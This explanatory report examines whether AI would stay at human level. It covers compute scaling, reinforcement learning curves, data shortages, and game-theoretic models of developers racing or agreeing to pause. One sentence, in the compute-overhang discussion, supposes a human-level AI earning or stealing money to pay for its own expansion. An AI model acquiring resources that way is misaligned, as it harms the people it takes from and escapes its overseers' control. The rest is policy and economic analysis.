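The point where extra compute stops helping also moves as models improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares six models from leading developers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while newer models generally kept improving with much more compute. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On another test, feedback on their scores helped some models benefit from more compute.

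Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of success and 300 give it 95%. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, 300 attempts will almost certainly all fail. And if it can't recognise a correct answer, it may be unable to pick one out of the 300. Longer thinking therefore works best on problems that the model solves only occasionally and that are easy to check. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 19 models, likewise concludes that extra thinking can't compensate when a problem is too hard for the model.

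A developer with a human-level AI would therefore probably soon use up the easy gains from letting it think longer. To get further gains, the developer would have to train a better model, which could then benefit from more thinking time.

### Teaching a model to think

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes the approaches that worked more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the results with an S-shaped curve:

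R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the model's score, R₀ its score before this training, and A the ceiling. C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, A is 80%, M is 100 units and B is 1, the scores are:

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 21% |
| 10 | 25% |
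| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 79% |

Two tenfold increases in the middle of the curve each add about 25 points, and the next adds only 5. A developer with 100 units could mistake the middle of the curve for a straight line that continues upward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at amounts of compute that most projects can't afford. Before then, a straight line and an S-curve both fit the data extremely well. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, and forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, so a developer can't rely on them when deciding whether to buy ten times as much compute.

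The ceiling on a model's performance depends on the training recipe. One recipe can improve a model faster at first and still end at a lower score than another. A plateau may therefore mean that developers need a better recipe, not that the model has reached a natural limit of intelligence.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two uses of compute in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, drawing on data from OpenAI's early reasoning models. Reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. If the original training cost $1 million and each answer costs 10 cents, longer thinking would raise the price of an answer to $10, while training for the same gain would cost $10 billion. The training would pay for itself only after about a billion answers. Developers could afford early increases because they had started with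 so little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data behind this ratio and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models came out. It adds that training can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't have done before with any amount of thinking. The second point matters more for superintelligence, because a developer might accept a poor ratio if the alternative were a model that never solves the problem.

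### Where more compute has taken machines past people

In the board game Go, compute took a program far past human level. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. At each position, the program searched ahead and found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to choose those moves without the search, which made the next search better. The program could determine the winner of every game from the rules, so it never needed a human teacher.

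Redwood Research estimates from one training run that each tenfold increase in compute added 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability, though perhaps only one if the program couldn't search during play. These numbers are rough because they come from reading a graph by eye. The program's improvement didn't slow noticeably as it passed the best humans. In chess, the program Stockfish had a rating of 3545 in 2023, compared with 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Under the standard rating formula, Carlsen would be expected to score less than 2 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

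These programs became strong by searching selectively, not by brute force. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs 35 times as much compute to look one move further ahead. Ten times the compute lets it look about two-thirds of a move further in chess, and less than half a move further in Go, which has roughly 250 legal moves per position. Go programs became strong only when they learned which moves were worth examining. An AI working on a scientific problem has far more options at every step, so extra search compute will achieve little unless training has also taught it where to look.

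Board games are also very easy to learn from, because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. Mathematics is a harder test, since a proof can use ideas that nobody has thought of, but a computer can still check each step. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with versions that a computer can check. Another AI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. All of this took a great deal of compute. Some of the other results they list are still candidate proofs, but several go beyond what human experts had managed.

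Theory doesn't suggest a ceiling at human level either. Genewein and colleagues place machine intelligence on a continuum that ends at *Universal AI*, an ideal agent that considers every explanation a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Real computers can only approximate this agent, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but with more compute they can consider more explanations and look further ahead. Humans have no special position on this continuum. But we can't tell from the theory how much compute each improvement would take, or whether going far beyond human intelligence is practical.

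### What happens when the human data runs out?

A larger model needs more data as well as more compute. According to Understanding AI, researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers should double the number of training tokens whenever they double the size of the model. Training compute is proportional to size multiplied by data, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the data. A developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 95 trillion for ten times the compute and 300 trillion for a hundred times.

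There may not be enough good text for that. A 2022 study estimated the total at about 9 trillion words. Another found that models could be trained on the same text up to four times with little loss, which would help with one or two tenfold increases but not many more.

AI-written data could fill some of the gap if developers can filter out the mistakes. In mathematics, they can discard solutions that fail a check and train the next model on the rest. Because checking a solution is easier than finding one, the filtered data can be better than the model's usual work. Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated data, from simulations and real-world experience, might overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

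This is much harder for work that nobody can check quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, said that building them depends heavily on scarce human experts and that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera and described their work, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and learning how to use them would take more time.

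Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic, because people learn from so little data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed far more practice. An AI that discovered a learning method as efficient as a human's could pick up new subjects from a small number of examples. Humans show that such a method exists, which is a good reason to doubt that the data shortage is permanent. But finding it would take a research breakthrough, which buying more chips doesn't guarantee. For work that can't be checked quickly, a lack of data may therefore delay the outcome the instability argument predicts, even if compute is plentiful.

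Progress is also uneven across fields where answers are easy to check. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics tests in September 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on software engineering, where programs can also be tested automatically.

### Does computational complexity set a limit?

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even an enormous computer can solve only slightly larger versions of them. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that designing intelligence may be one of these problems. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, he said, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

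That figure assumes that the original team could build only its equal, although the team had just built something twice as intelligent as itself. In a follow-up, Naam used the more consistent assumption that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. The next AIs then reach 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never exceeds 4. Growth doesn't run away, but the limit is still four times the intelligence of the whole team. The calculation also assumes fixed resources. If ten times the compute let each designer do ten times as much design work, the limit would rise from 4 to 40.

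Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a broader case against such arguments. Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, while practical problems are often easier and rarely need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famously intractable problem, but computers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities and found a route through 1.9 million places that is within 0.05% of the best possible length. An AI can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows lines painted on the floor.

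Gwern also argues that small advantages on individual tasks can add up to large differences in results. Whatever limits complexity theory imposes apply to human brains as well. An AI only needs better shortcuts than people use to surpass them, not perfect solutions to intractable problems.

This convincingly answers the claim that complexity will keep AI near human level, but it doesn't show that more compute will bring large gains. If a problem doubles in difficulty with every extra element, ten times the compute is only enough to handle about three more elements, however large the problem already was. This would be another example of what Dearnaley describes, where gains are steady but take a lot of compute.

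### Could human text be the ceiling?

None of these limits falls specifically at human level. Loss curves don't bend there, and human ability has no special status in complexity theory or the mathematics of Universal AI. The best reason to expect a ceiling near human ability is that language models learn by imitating human writing. For example, a perfect imitator of an average chess player would make the same mistakes as the player.

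Understanding AI compares AI to a physics student who reaches the edge of current knowledge after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. Similarly, AI performance on many tasks might level off around human level once a model has learned what people know. To go further, the model would have to make discoveries, which often requires slow experiments in the real world. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb.

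But the training data includes the work of the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and historians. A model that learned all of it would know far more than any one person. If imitation limits how capable a model can become, that limit is therefore closer to expert level in every field, the lower bar for superintelligence, than to the level of a typical person. A model can also do better than individual writers by combining what they wrote. If ten people make different mistakes on the same problem, their most common answer may be better than any one person's usual work.

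Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. An author who multiplies two large prime numbers can easily write down the product and then the two primes. A model that has read only the product has to factor it to predict the primes. Training on human text therefore rewards some abilities that its writers didn't have, although a model may never acquire them.

Reinforcement learning removes the ceiling wherever a computer can check the result, because training then rewards any method that succeeds, including ones no human has used. The argument from imitation was published in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and recent results in mathematics are evidence against it. The argument remains plausible for management, politics and much of science, where results arrive late or depend on human opinion. Dearnaley expects progress in such fields to slow past human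 level, because developers would have to create training data better than anything people have written. Redwood Research also thinks returns in some fields could diminish sharply just beyond the human range.

In those fields, it would be hard to tell whether an AI had stopped improving. People grading the answers may not recognise one that is better than their own, so scores could level off near human level even while the AI kept getting better.

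## Why would developers scale at once instead of waiting?

The instability argument predicts that a developer with a human-level AI will scale it up at once. It has five premises:

1. At human level, more compute makes an AI markedly more capable.
2. The extra capability is worth more to the developer than the compute costs.
3. The developer can get the compute.
4. Waiting wouldn't save enough to make up for the delay.
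5. No law, agreement or fear of the result stops the developer.

If all five are true, AI won't stay at human level for long. Premises 2 and 4 are easy to confuse, but an investment can be worth making and still be worth putting off. A training run that costs $10 billion and earns $12 billion is profitable today, but if the same run will cost $2 billion next year, the developer may do better to wait.

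### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no established name, but parts of it are old. Bostrom gave the clearest early version in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He predicted that the value of further improvements would "skyrocket" once AI reached human level, and that funding would rise as a result. He added that faster processors would make the AI think faster even if nobody improved the software. If speed doubled every 18 months, the AI would think eight times as fast after four and a half years.

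Bostrom also expected every step towards superintelligence to bring enormous economic payoffs, with no natural stopping point. A developer that has just made money by bringing its AI up to human level has the same reason to improve it further.

His case rests only partly on spending. He also expected AIs to help build better AIs, and the faster processors in his example come from general progress in the chip industry. His 2014 book is closer to the instability argument. In it, he points out that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that an AI's new abilities at human level would attract investment.

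The one exception he allowed was strong political opposition, which he thought conceivable at human level and beyond because people might see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Below human level, he thought the economic and military motives would easily overpower any resistance. Premise 5 is therefore most open to doubt at human level and beyond, where the argument depends on it.

A developer that wanted to stop at human level would also have trouble telling when its AI had reached it, because an AI's abilities are uneven. Customers complain about the weakest abilities, which pushes the developer to keep scaling. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure across the economy, because the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, so automating them becomes more valuable.

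### Scale now or wait a year?

If the run that produced the human-level AI cost $1 billion, a run with ten times the compute would cost $10 billion. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 4.5. A year later, the larger run would therefore cost about $2.2 billion, so waiting would save about $7.8 billion. The developer should scale now only if having the better AI a year earlier is worth more than that.

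If ten million customers would each pay an extra $1,000 a year for the better AI, the developer would take in an extra $10 billion a year and should scale. But if running the AI costs half of that, the gain is only $5 billion a year, and the developer should wait.

If the first run instead cost $100 billion, the tenfold run would cost $1 trillion, and waiting a year would save about $780 billion. Each of the same ten million customers would have to bring in an extra $78,000 of profit to justify scaling now. The argument for scaling at once is therefore strong only if human-level AI is cheap to train.

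The rate at which costs fall matters less, because waiting can't save more than the $10 billion that the run costs today. If only hardware improved, waiting a year would save $3.3 billion. Genewein and colleagues also cite a 13-fold average yearly fall in the price of running AI models. If training costs fell that fast, waiting a year would save $9.2 billion.

Each year of waiting also saves less than the one before. After the first year, the run costs $2.2 billion, so a second year saves only $1.7 billion. A developer should scale as soon as waiting another year would save less than getting access a year earlier is worth. The table shows how long a developer would wait under that rule if costs keep falling 4.5-fold a year and the value of access doesn't change.

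| Cost of the larger run today | A year's access is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 years | No wait | No wait |
| $100 billion | 3 years | 2 years | No wait |
| $1 trillion | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |

If a run costs a hundred times as much, the wait is at most three years longer. So a high price only delays scaling, provided that costs keep falling. Costs fall partly because developers buy chips and pay for research. If every developer waited, costs would fall more slowly, and waiting would save less.

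Developers can also scale in smaller steps. Twice the original compute costs $2 billion, and waiting a year saves only $1.6 billion of that. Longer thinking requires no large payment, because customers can buy it one answer at a time. For example, an answer to a problem worth $1,000 to solve might cost $1, or $10 with ten times the thinking. The extra $9 is worth paying if it raises the chance of success by at least one percentage point, and few customers would wait a year to save $7.

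### Would the first human-level AI be cheap?

*Why We Need Friendly AI* describes a case in which chips keep getting better, but the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to write. When somebody finally succeeds, there is far more cheap computing power in the world than the new AI needs, which is called a *compute overhang*. The first human-level run would use a small part of the computing power its developer could afford, so scaling it up tenfold would be an easy decision.

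A reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 chapter on the speed of the transition to superintelligence, considers the objection that developers should already have paid for more compute by the time an AI reaches human level, if more compute also helps an AI below that level. The first human-level AI would then come from the largest run that anyone could pay for, so nobody could afford one ten times larger.

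The same reader suggests two replies. The first is that an AI's ability to use resources might jump suddenly, as when a system that couldn't read at all learns to read. But the jump would then need an explanation, and the overhang can't be that explanation. The second is that a human-level AI can earn or steal money and so pay for its own expansion. This reply seems better, but an AI slightly below human level could earn money too, so income would probably rise gradually.

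The objection fits language models well, because their developers have scaled them step by step. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The objection therefore removes the sudden jump from the instability argument. But if developers were already scaling as fast as they could, it gives them no reason to stop at human level.

### What a rival changes

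Suppose that a second developer has its own human-level AI. A better AI brings in $3 billion of new business over the year for any developer that has one. It also takes $9 billion of profit from a rival that doesn't. Scaling now still costs $7.8 billion more than scaling next year. A developer with no rival would wait, because the $3 billion of new business is less than the extra $7.8 billion cost. The table gives one developer's result in billions of dollars, compared with what it would get if both waited.

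| | Rival waits | Rival scales now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −9.0 |
| Developer scales now | +4.2 | −4.8 |

If the rival waits, the developer gains $4.2 billion by scaling. If the rival scales, the developer loses $4.8 billion by scaling too and $9 billion by waiting. Scaling is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so they both scale. Each ends up $4.8 billion worse off than if they had both waited, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

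"Both wait" isn't an *equilibrium*, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing only its own. It would become one if a developer that scaled alone took less than $4.8 billion from its rival, because the new business and the captured profit would then total less than the $7.8 billion saved by waiting. With a trillion-dollar run, a developer would have to take more than $770 billion from its rival to gain by scaling alone. Competition therefore strengthens the argument when scaling costs about as much as the profit at stake, but makes little difference when it costs far more.

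### How much safety would a race cost?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

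The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

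s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, always with μ equal to 1. At that value, the most capable team with full precautions would only tie with the least capable team with none.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
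|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes a disaster less likely, and so do fewer teams in all of these cases. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes it more likely, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

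The model assumes that every team races and that the first AI is powerful enough to decide everything, so it can't show that developers would race. Each team also makes a single choice and can't react when a rival slows down. The model is more useful for showing what happens to caution once a race has begun. If safety work takes time, a team that waits to finish it before scaling accepts a greater chance of losing.

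### Does the risk of disaster make developers wait?

Suppose that scaling now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies, each worth $500 billion, and that waiting a year would make the larger run safe. The expected loss is $5 billion for each company, whether one of them scales or both do. The results from the two-developer game become:

| | Rival waits | Rival scales now |
|---|---|---|
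| Developer waits | 0 | −14.0 |
| Developer scales now | −0.8 | −9.8 |

"Both wait" is now an equilibrium, because a developer that scaled alone would lose $0.8 billion. But "both scale" is still an equilibrium. If the rival scales, the developer faces the disaster whatever it does, and by waiting it would also lose customers. A developer therefore does better to scale if it thinks the chance that its rival will scale is above 16%.

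*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how fear of coming second can remove the value of waiting, so players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. The table shows how that could happen, since the expected loss is the same in both rows when the rival scales. But the size of the catastrophe still matters to a developer that isn't sure what its rival will do. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, the developer should wait unless it thought the rival was at least 92% likely to scale.

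In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same change from competition to coordination in a more detailed model. Each of two firms scales until it decides to stop for good. Scaling raises a firm's profits, lowers its rival's, and may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm compares the proportional gain in profit with the risk. If another month of scaling would raise all its future profits by 3% but carry a 1% chance of ending them, it continues. Once the gain falls below the risk, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

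If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then have no reason to continue. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster monitoring can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop first.

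A later model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the leading AI poses a risk only while it is ahead of that research. Firms can race, or they can *pace* themselves by staying level with safety research. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high.

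The risk of disaster has to be surprisingly high before pacing is more profitable than racing. Suppose the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Two evenly matched firms then earn more by pacing only if the yearly risk exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If profits grow by 10% a year with racing and 5% with pacing, the risk has to exceed 5% a year. At 4%, both firms would earn more by racing, even though there would be about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

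### Costs and benefits that developers don't count

The firms in these models care only about their own profits, but a disaster could harm many other people. If it would do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, a 1% risk has an expected cost of $100 billion to the public, compared with $5 billion to each company. Making the developer legally liable would close only part of this gap, because a company worth $500 billion can't pay $10 trillion. Requiring it to insure the whole amount would close more of it, since the developer would have to pay a premium of at least $100 billion before the run.

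Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they counted some of these social losses. Some developers may do so voluntarily, because a sufficiently bad disaster would also harm their leaders and staff in ways that a company's share price doesn't measure.

Even without a disaster, a developer's profit differs from the benefit to society. In the first version of the two-developer game, a lone developer earns $12 billion by scaling, but $9 billion of that comes from its rival, and the two companies together lose $4.8 billion. Their customers, however, may gain far more than they pay. If the better AI is worth $30 billion to customers who pay $12 billion for it, they gain $18 billion that the developer doesn't receive. Scaling could then be better for society even when the developer would rather wait.

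The instability argument is a prediction about what developers will do, so harms or benefits that they ignore don't refute it. These effects matter indirectly, because they give governments a reason to tax, subsidise or forbid large training runs.

### Could the chips earn more by serving customers?

A developer can't serve customers with chips it is using to train a larger AI. If the $10 billion run takes 100 days, the chips cost $100 million a day. But if customers would pay $150 million a day to use the existing AI on those chips, the run costs the developer $15 billion in lost income. A run 4.5 times cheaper in a year would cost $3.3 billion, so waiting would save $11.7 billion instead of the $7.8 billion calculated from the cost of the chips.

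The objection is strongest just after an AI reaches human level, when many employers may want to use it. Genewein and colleagues expect very heavy demand in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Reaching human level may therefore make chips harder to spare, even as it makes a better AI more valuable.

But customers' payments can fund the next training run. A developer that earns $150 million a day could save the price of a $10 billion run in 67 days if it had no other expenses. Serving customers can also be a form of scaling, if they pay for the AI to think for longer. This objection is a reason to expect a developer to divide its chips between customers and training. Customer demand would keep AI at human level only if serving customers remained the better use of nearly all chips, including new ones.

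Genewein and colleagues suggest that the opposite could happen, because AI research and large simulations that generate training data could take up much of the new computing power. That would leave less compute for customers, so the cost of using AI would fall more slowly than they estimate.

### Can developers agree to wait?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men expressed the preference of the developer in the second version of the game, who will wait if the rival waits. But expressing it commits them to little when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

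An agreement to wait can work just by fining violators. In the first version of the game, a developer gains $4.2 billion by scaling alone. A $5 billion fine turns that gain into a loss of $0.8 billion, so "both wait" becomes an equilibrium. But the fine has to be larger than the gain, and somebody has to detect the violation.

A rival's response can deter cheating, as a fine can. Suppose a rival notices the larger run after three months and immediately catches up. The developer that scaled first takes only a quarter of the $9 billion and ends up $2.6 billion worse off than if it had waited. With these numbers, cheating is profitable only if the developer can keep its lead for more than about six months. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

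Another approach is to make losing less bad for the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers a promise by developers to share extremely large profits from AI. In the racing model, such a promise would reduce enmity, because every team would gain something from the winner's success. With two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. The promise would do less if the teams want to win for reasons other than money.

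Governments face a similar choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for a national race is weak even on grounds of self-interest. That case assumes, among other things, that another country is already racing or probably will. A government that acts on this assumption can make it true by giving other countries the same reason to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

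Countries might also threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to building superintelligence, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the threat would deter states only if they believed that others take superintelligence seriously and would risk a serious conflict to stop it. States have often failed to act on clearer dangers, such as North Korea's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to delay a project by months, but Mowshowitz isn't confident of even that.

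The two-developer game suggests why agreements are possible but fragile. When scaling is dangerous enough, both developers want the same outcome, which makes cooperation much easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. But each has to believe that the other sees the danger too. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible will scale whatever its more worried rival does, as in the first version of the game.

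### Where self-improvement still matters

None of these calculations requires the AI to do any research. The developers only have to buy the chips and run a larger version of a training program they already have. A rule against letting AI work on its own design would therefore not keep it at human level.

But self-improvement can strengthen the case for scaling at once. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on compute, and a larger AI would help its researchers raise algorithmic efficiency fourfold in a year instead of threefold. By the end of the year, the developer could do a third more with the same compute, which is worth $10 billion a year. That is more than the $7.8 billion it would save by waiting, even if no customer ever used the larger AI.

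Scaling could also make self-improvement possible. If ten or a hundred times the compute brings an AI from the level of a typical person to that of a good researcher, it may be able to do the research needed to improve itself further, though its improvements might not build on each other.

Soares and Bensinger still think self-improvement has a decent chance of being important early on, because the first general AIs might become much more capable by studying their own design. They also expect a self-improving AI to be harder to understand and to align with human goals.

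Better methods matter most when compute is scarce. A developer that has run out of money, chips or electricity can't scale, so it can make progress only by using what it has more efficiently. The same is true if a law limits the size of training runs. Such a law would block the tenfold run, but an AI that found a method ten times as efficient could produce the same improvement without breaking the law.

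## Have developers had the compute to scale, and have they used it?

The instability argument rests on the premises that a developer can get the compute to scale a human-level AI and that no law, agreement or fear will stop the developer from scaling it. Nobody can test these premises directly yet, because there is no AI that everyone accepts as human-level. The best evidence available is the decisions developers have made over the years about how much compute to buy, what to train with it and when to hold back.

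### How much spare compute would there be?

A developer with a new human-level AI can scale it immediately only if the developer has spare compute, and the amount to spare depends on how the AI reached human level.

Developers have scaled language models step by step and have little compute to spare, so they need more chips, power and buildings before they can do a training run ten times larger than the last. Methods have also improved gradually. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Developers put these gains into the next large run, so they never built up a large reserve of them.

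Suppose instead that somebody suddenly finds a learning method that reaches human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train the large language models of 2022. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, or 256-fold in four years, so a developer with enough compute for one of the largest runs of 2026 could scale the new AI about 250,000-fold without waiting. The AI would gain about 80 IQ points at Redwood Research's rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 270 at Dearnaley's rate of 50, though these rates may not hold for a new method.

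The case for such a method comes from the human brain. The instructions for building a brain fit into the genome, which is tiny compared with a language model's weights, yet that one basic design lets people learn to farm, prove theorems or run a company. This suggests there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found. If training with it needed only one graphics card, tens of thousands of people could train a human-level AI, and a promise by a few large companies to hold back would achieve little.

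However, when so much profit is at stake, a huge gain rarely goes undiscovered for years. The first version of a new method would also be crude, and its inventors would probably compensate with more compute, which could use up much of the overhang before the AI reached human level. Defenders of the scenario reply that something would have to hold the method back near human level, and that it's hard to say what. That's fair, but it applies only once somebody has found the method. A large overhang is therefore possible, but the history of language models gives little reason to expect one.

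### How fast can the supply grow?

A developer that has already used all the compute it can afford has to wait for the supply to grow. The table shows how long a tenfold increase would take at the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Compute per dollar and spending | 3.75-fold | 21 months |
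| Compute per dollar and efficiency | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| All three | 11.25-fold | 11 months |

The last two rows show effective compute. If spending stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Progress in methods might slow, though, because some methods work best in larger runs.

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a developer that spends $30 billion a year on compute would be spending $2.9 trillion after five years, close to a tenth of the American economy. Growth may already be slower. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If spending on compute grew by 77% a year, a tenfold increase in physical compute would take 28 months instead of 21. But capital spending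 also includes much that has nothing to do with AI, so spending on AI chips may have grown faster than the total.

Investors are still willing to fund AI developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would cover eight training runs at $10 billion each.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre in operation at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, a site with ten times the compute, built 21 months later, would need about 5.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A developer can spread a run across several sites, but each still needs a grid connection and enough generating capacity.

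Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about the near term. They think investment in energy and gigawatt-scale sites makes it credible that effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade.

These limits apply to the industry as a whole. One developer can grow faster by outbidding its rivals for chips, but that leaves fewer for the rivals.

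### Moving chips from experiments to training

A developer that can't buy more chips can still scale up training by reallocating the ones it has. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of the company's research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models that OpenAI didn't release. A developer with the same split when it builds a human-level AI could make its final runs several times larger.

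A developer that uses more of its compute for final training runs has less left for experiments. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute a year and uses 10 for final runs. The table shows what it would gain and lose on Ho and colleagues' capability scale by using more. On that scale, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.39, and better methods add 0.30 a year. The calculation assumes that the gain from better methods is proportional to the compute left for experiments.

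| Final runs | Units left for experiments | One-time gain from larger runs | Yearly loss from fewer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times larger | 70 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 5 times larger | 50 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 times larger | 0 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

If a developer makes its final training runs three times larger, it gains the equivalent of about four months of recent progress, and the experiments it gives up take nearly three years to cancel that gain. If it makes the runs ten times larger, the losses cancel the gain in about 16 months. A developer in a close race might well accept either option.

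The assumption behind the last column is crude. A developer also learns from its rivals' methods, which would make the loss smaller. But it needs small test runs to check whether a recipe works at a larger size, and a huge run without them could fail altogether.

The change would also take time. Even if the developer put all its research chips on one job, a run of 30 units would take 110 days. So even when human-level AI comes from the largest run anyone has tried, its developer probably has a several-fold overhang, which it can use only once and over a period of months.

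### Why GPT-5 was probably the smaller run

OpenAI doesn't always use as much compute as it could to train a model. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier generation of GPT had used far more than the one before.

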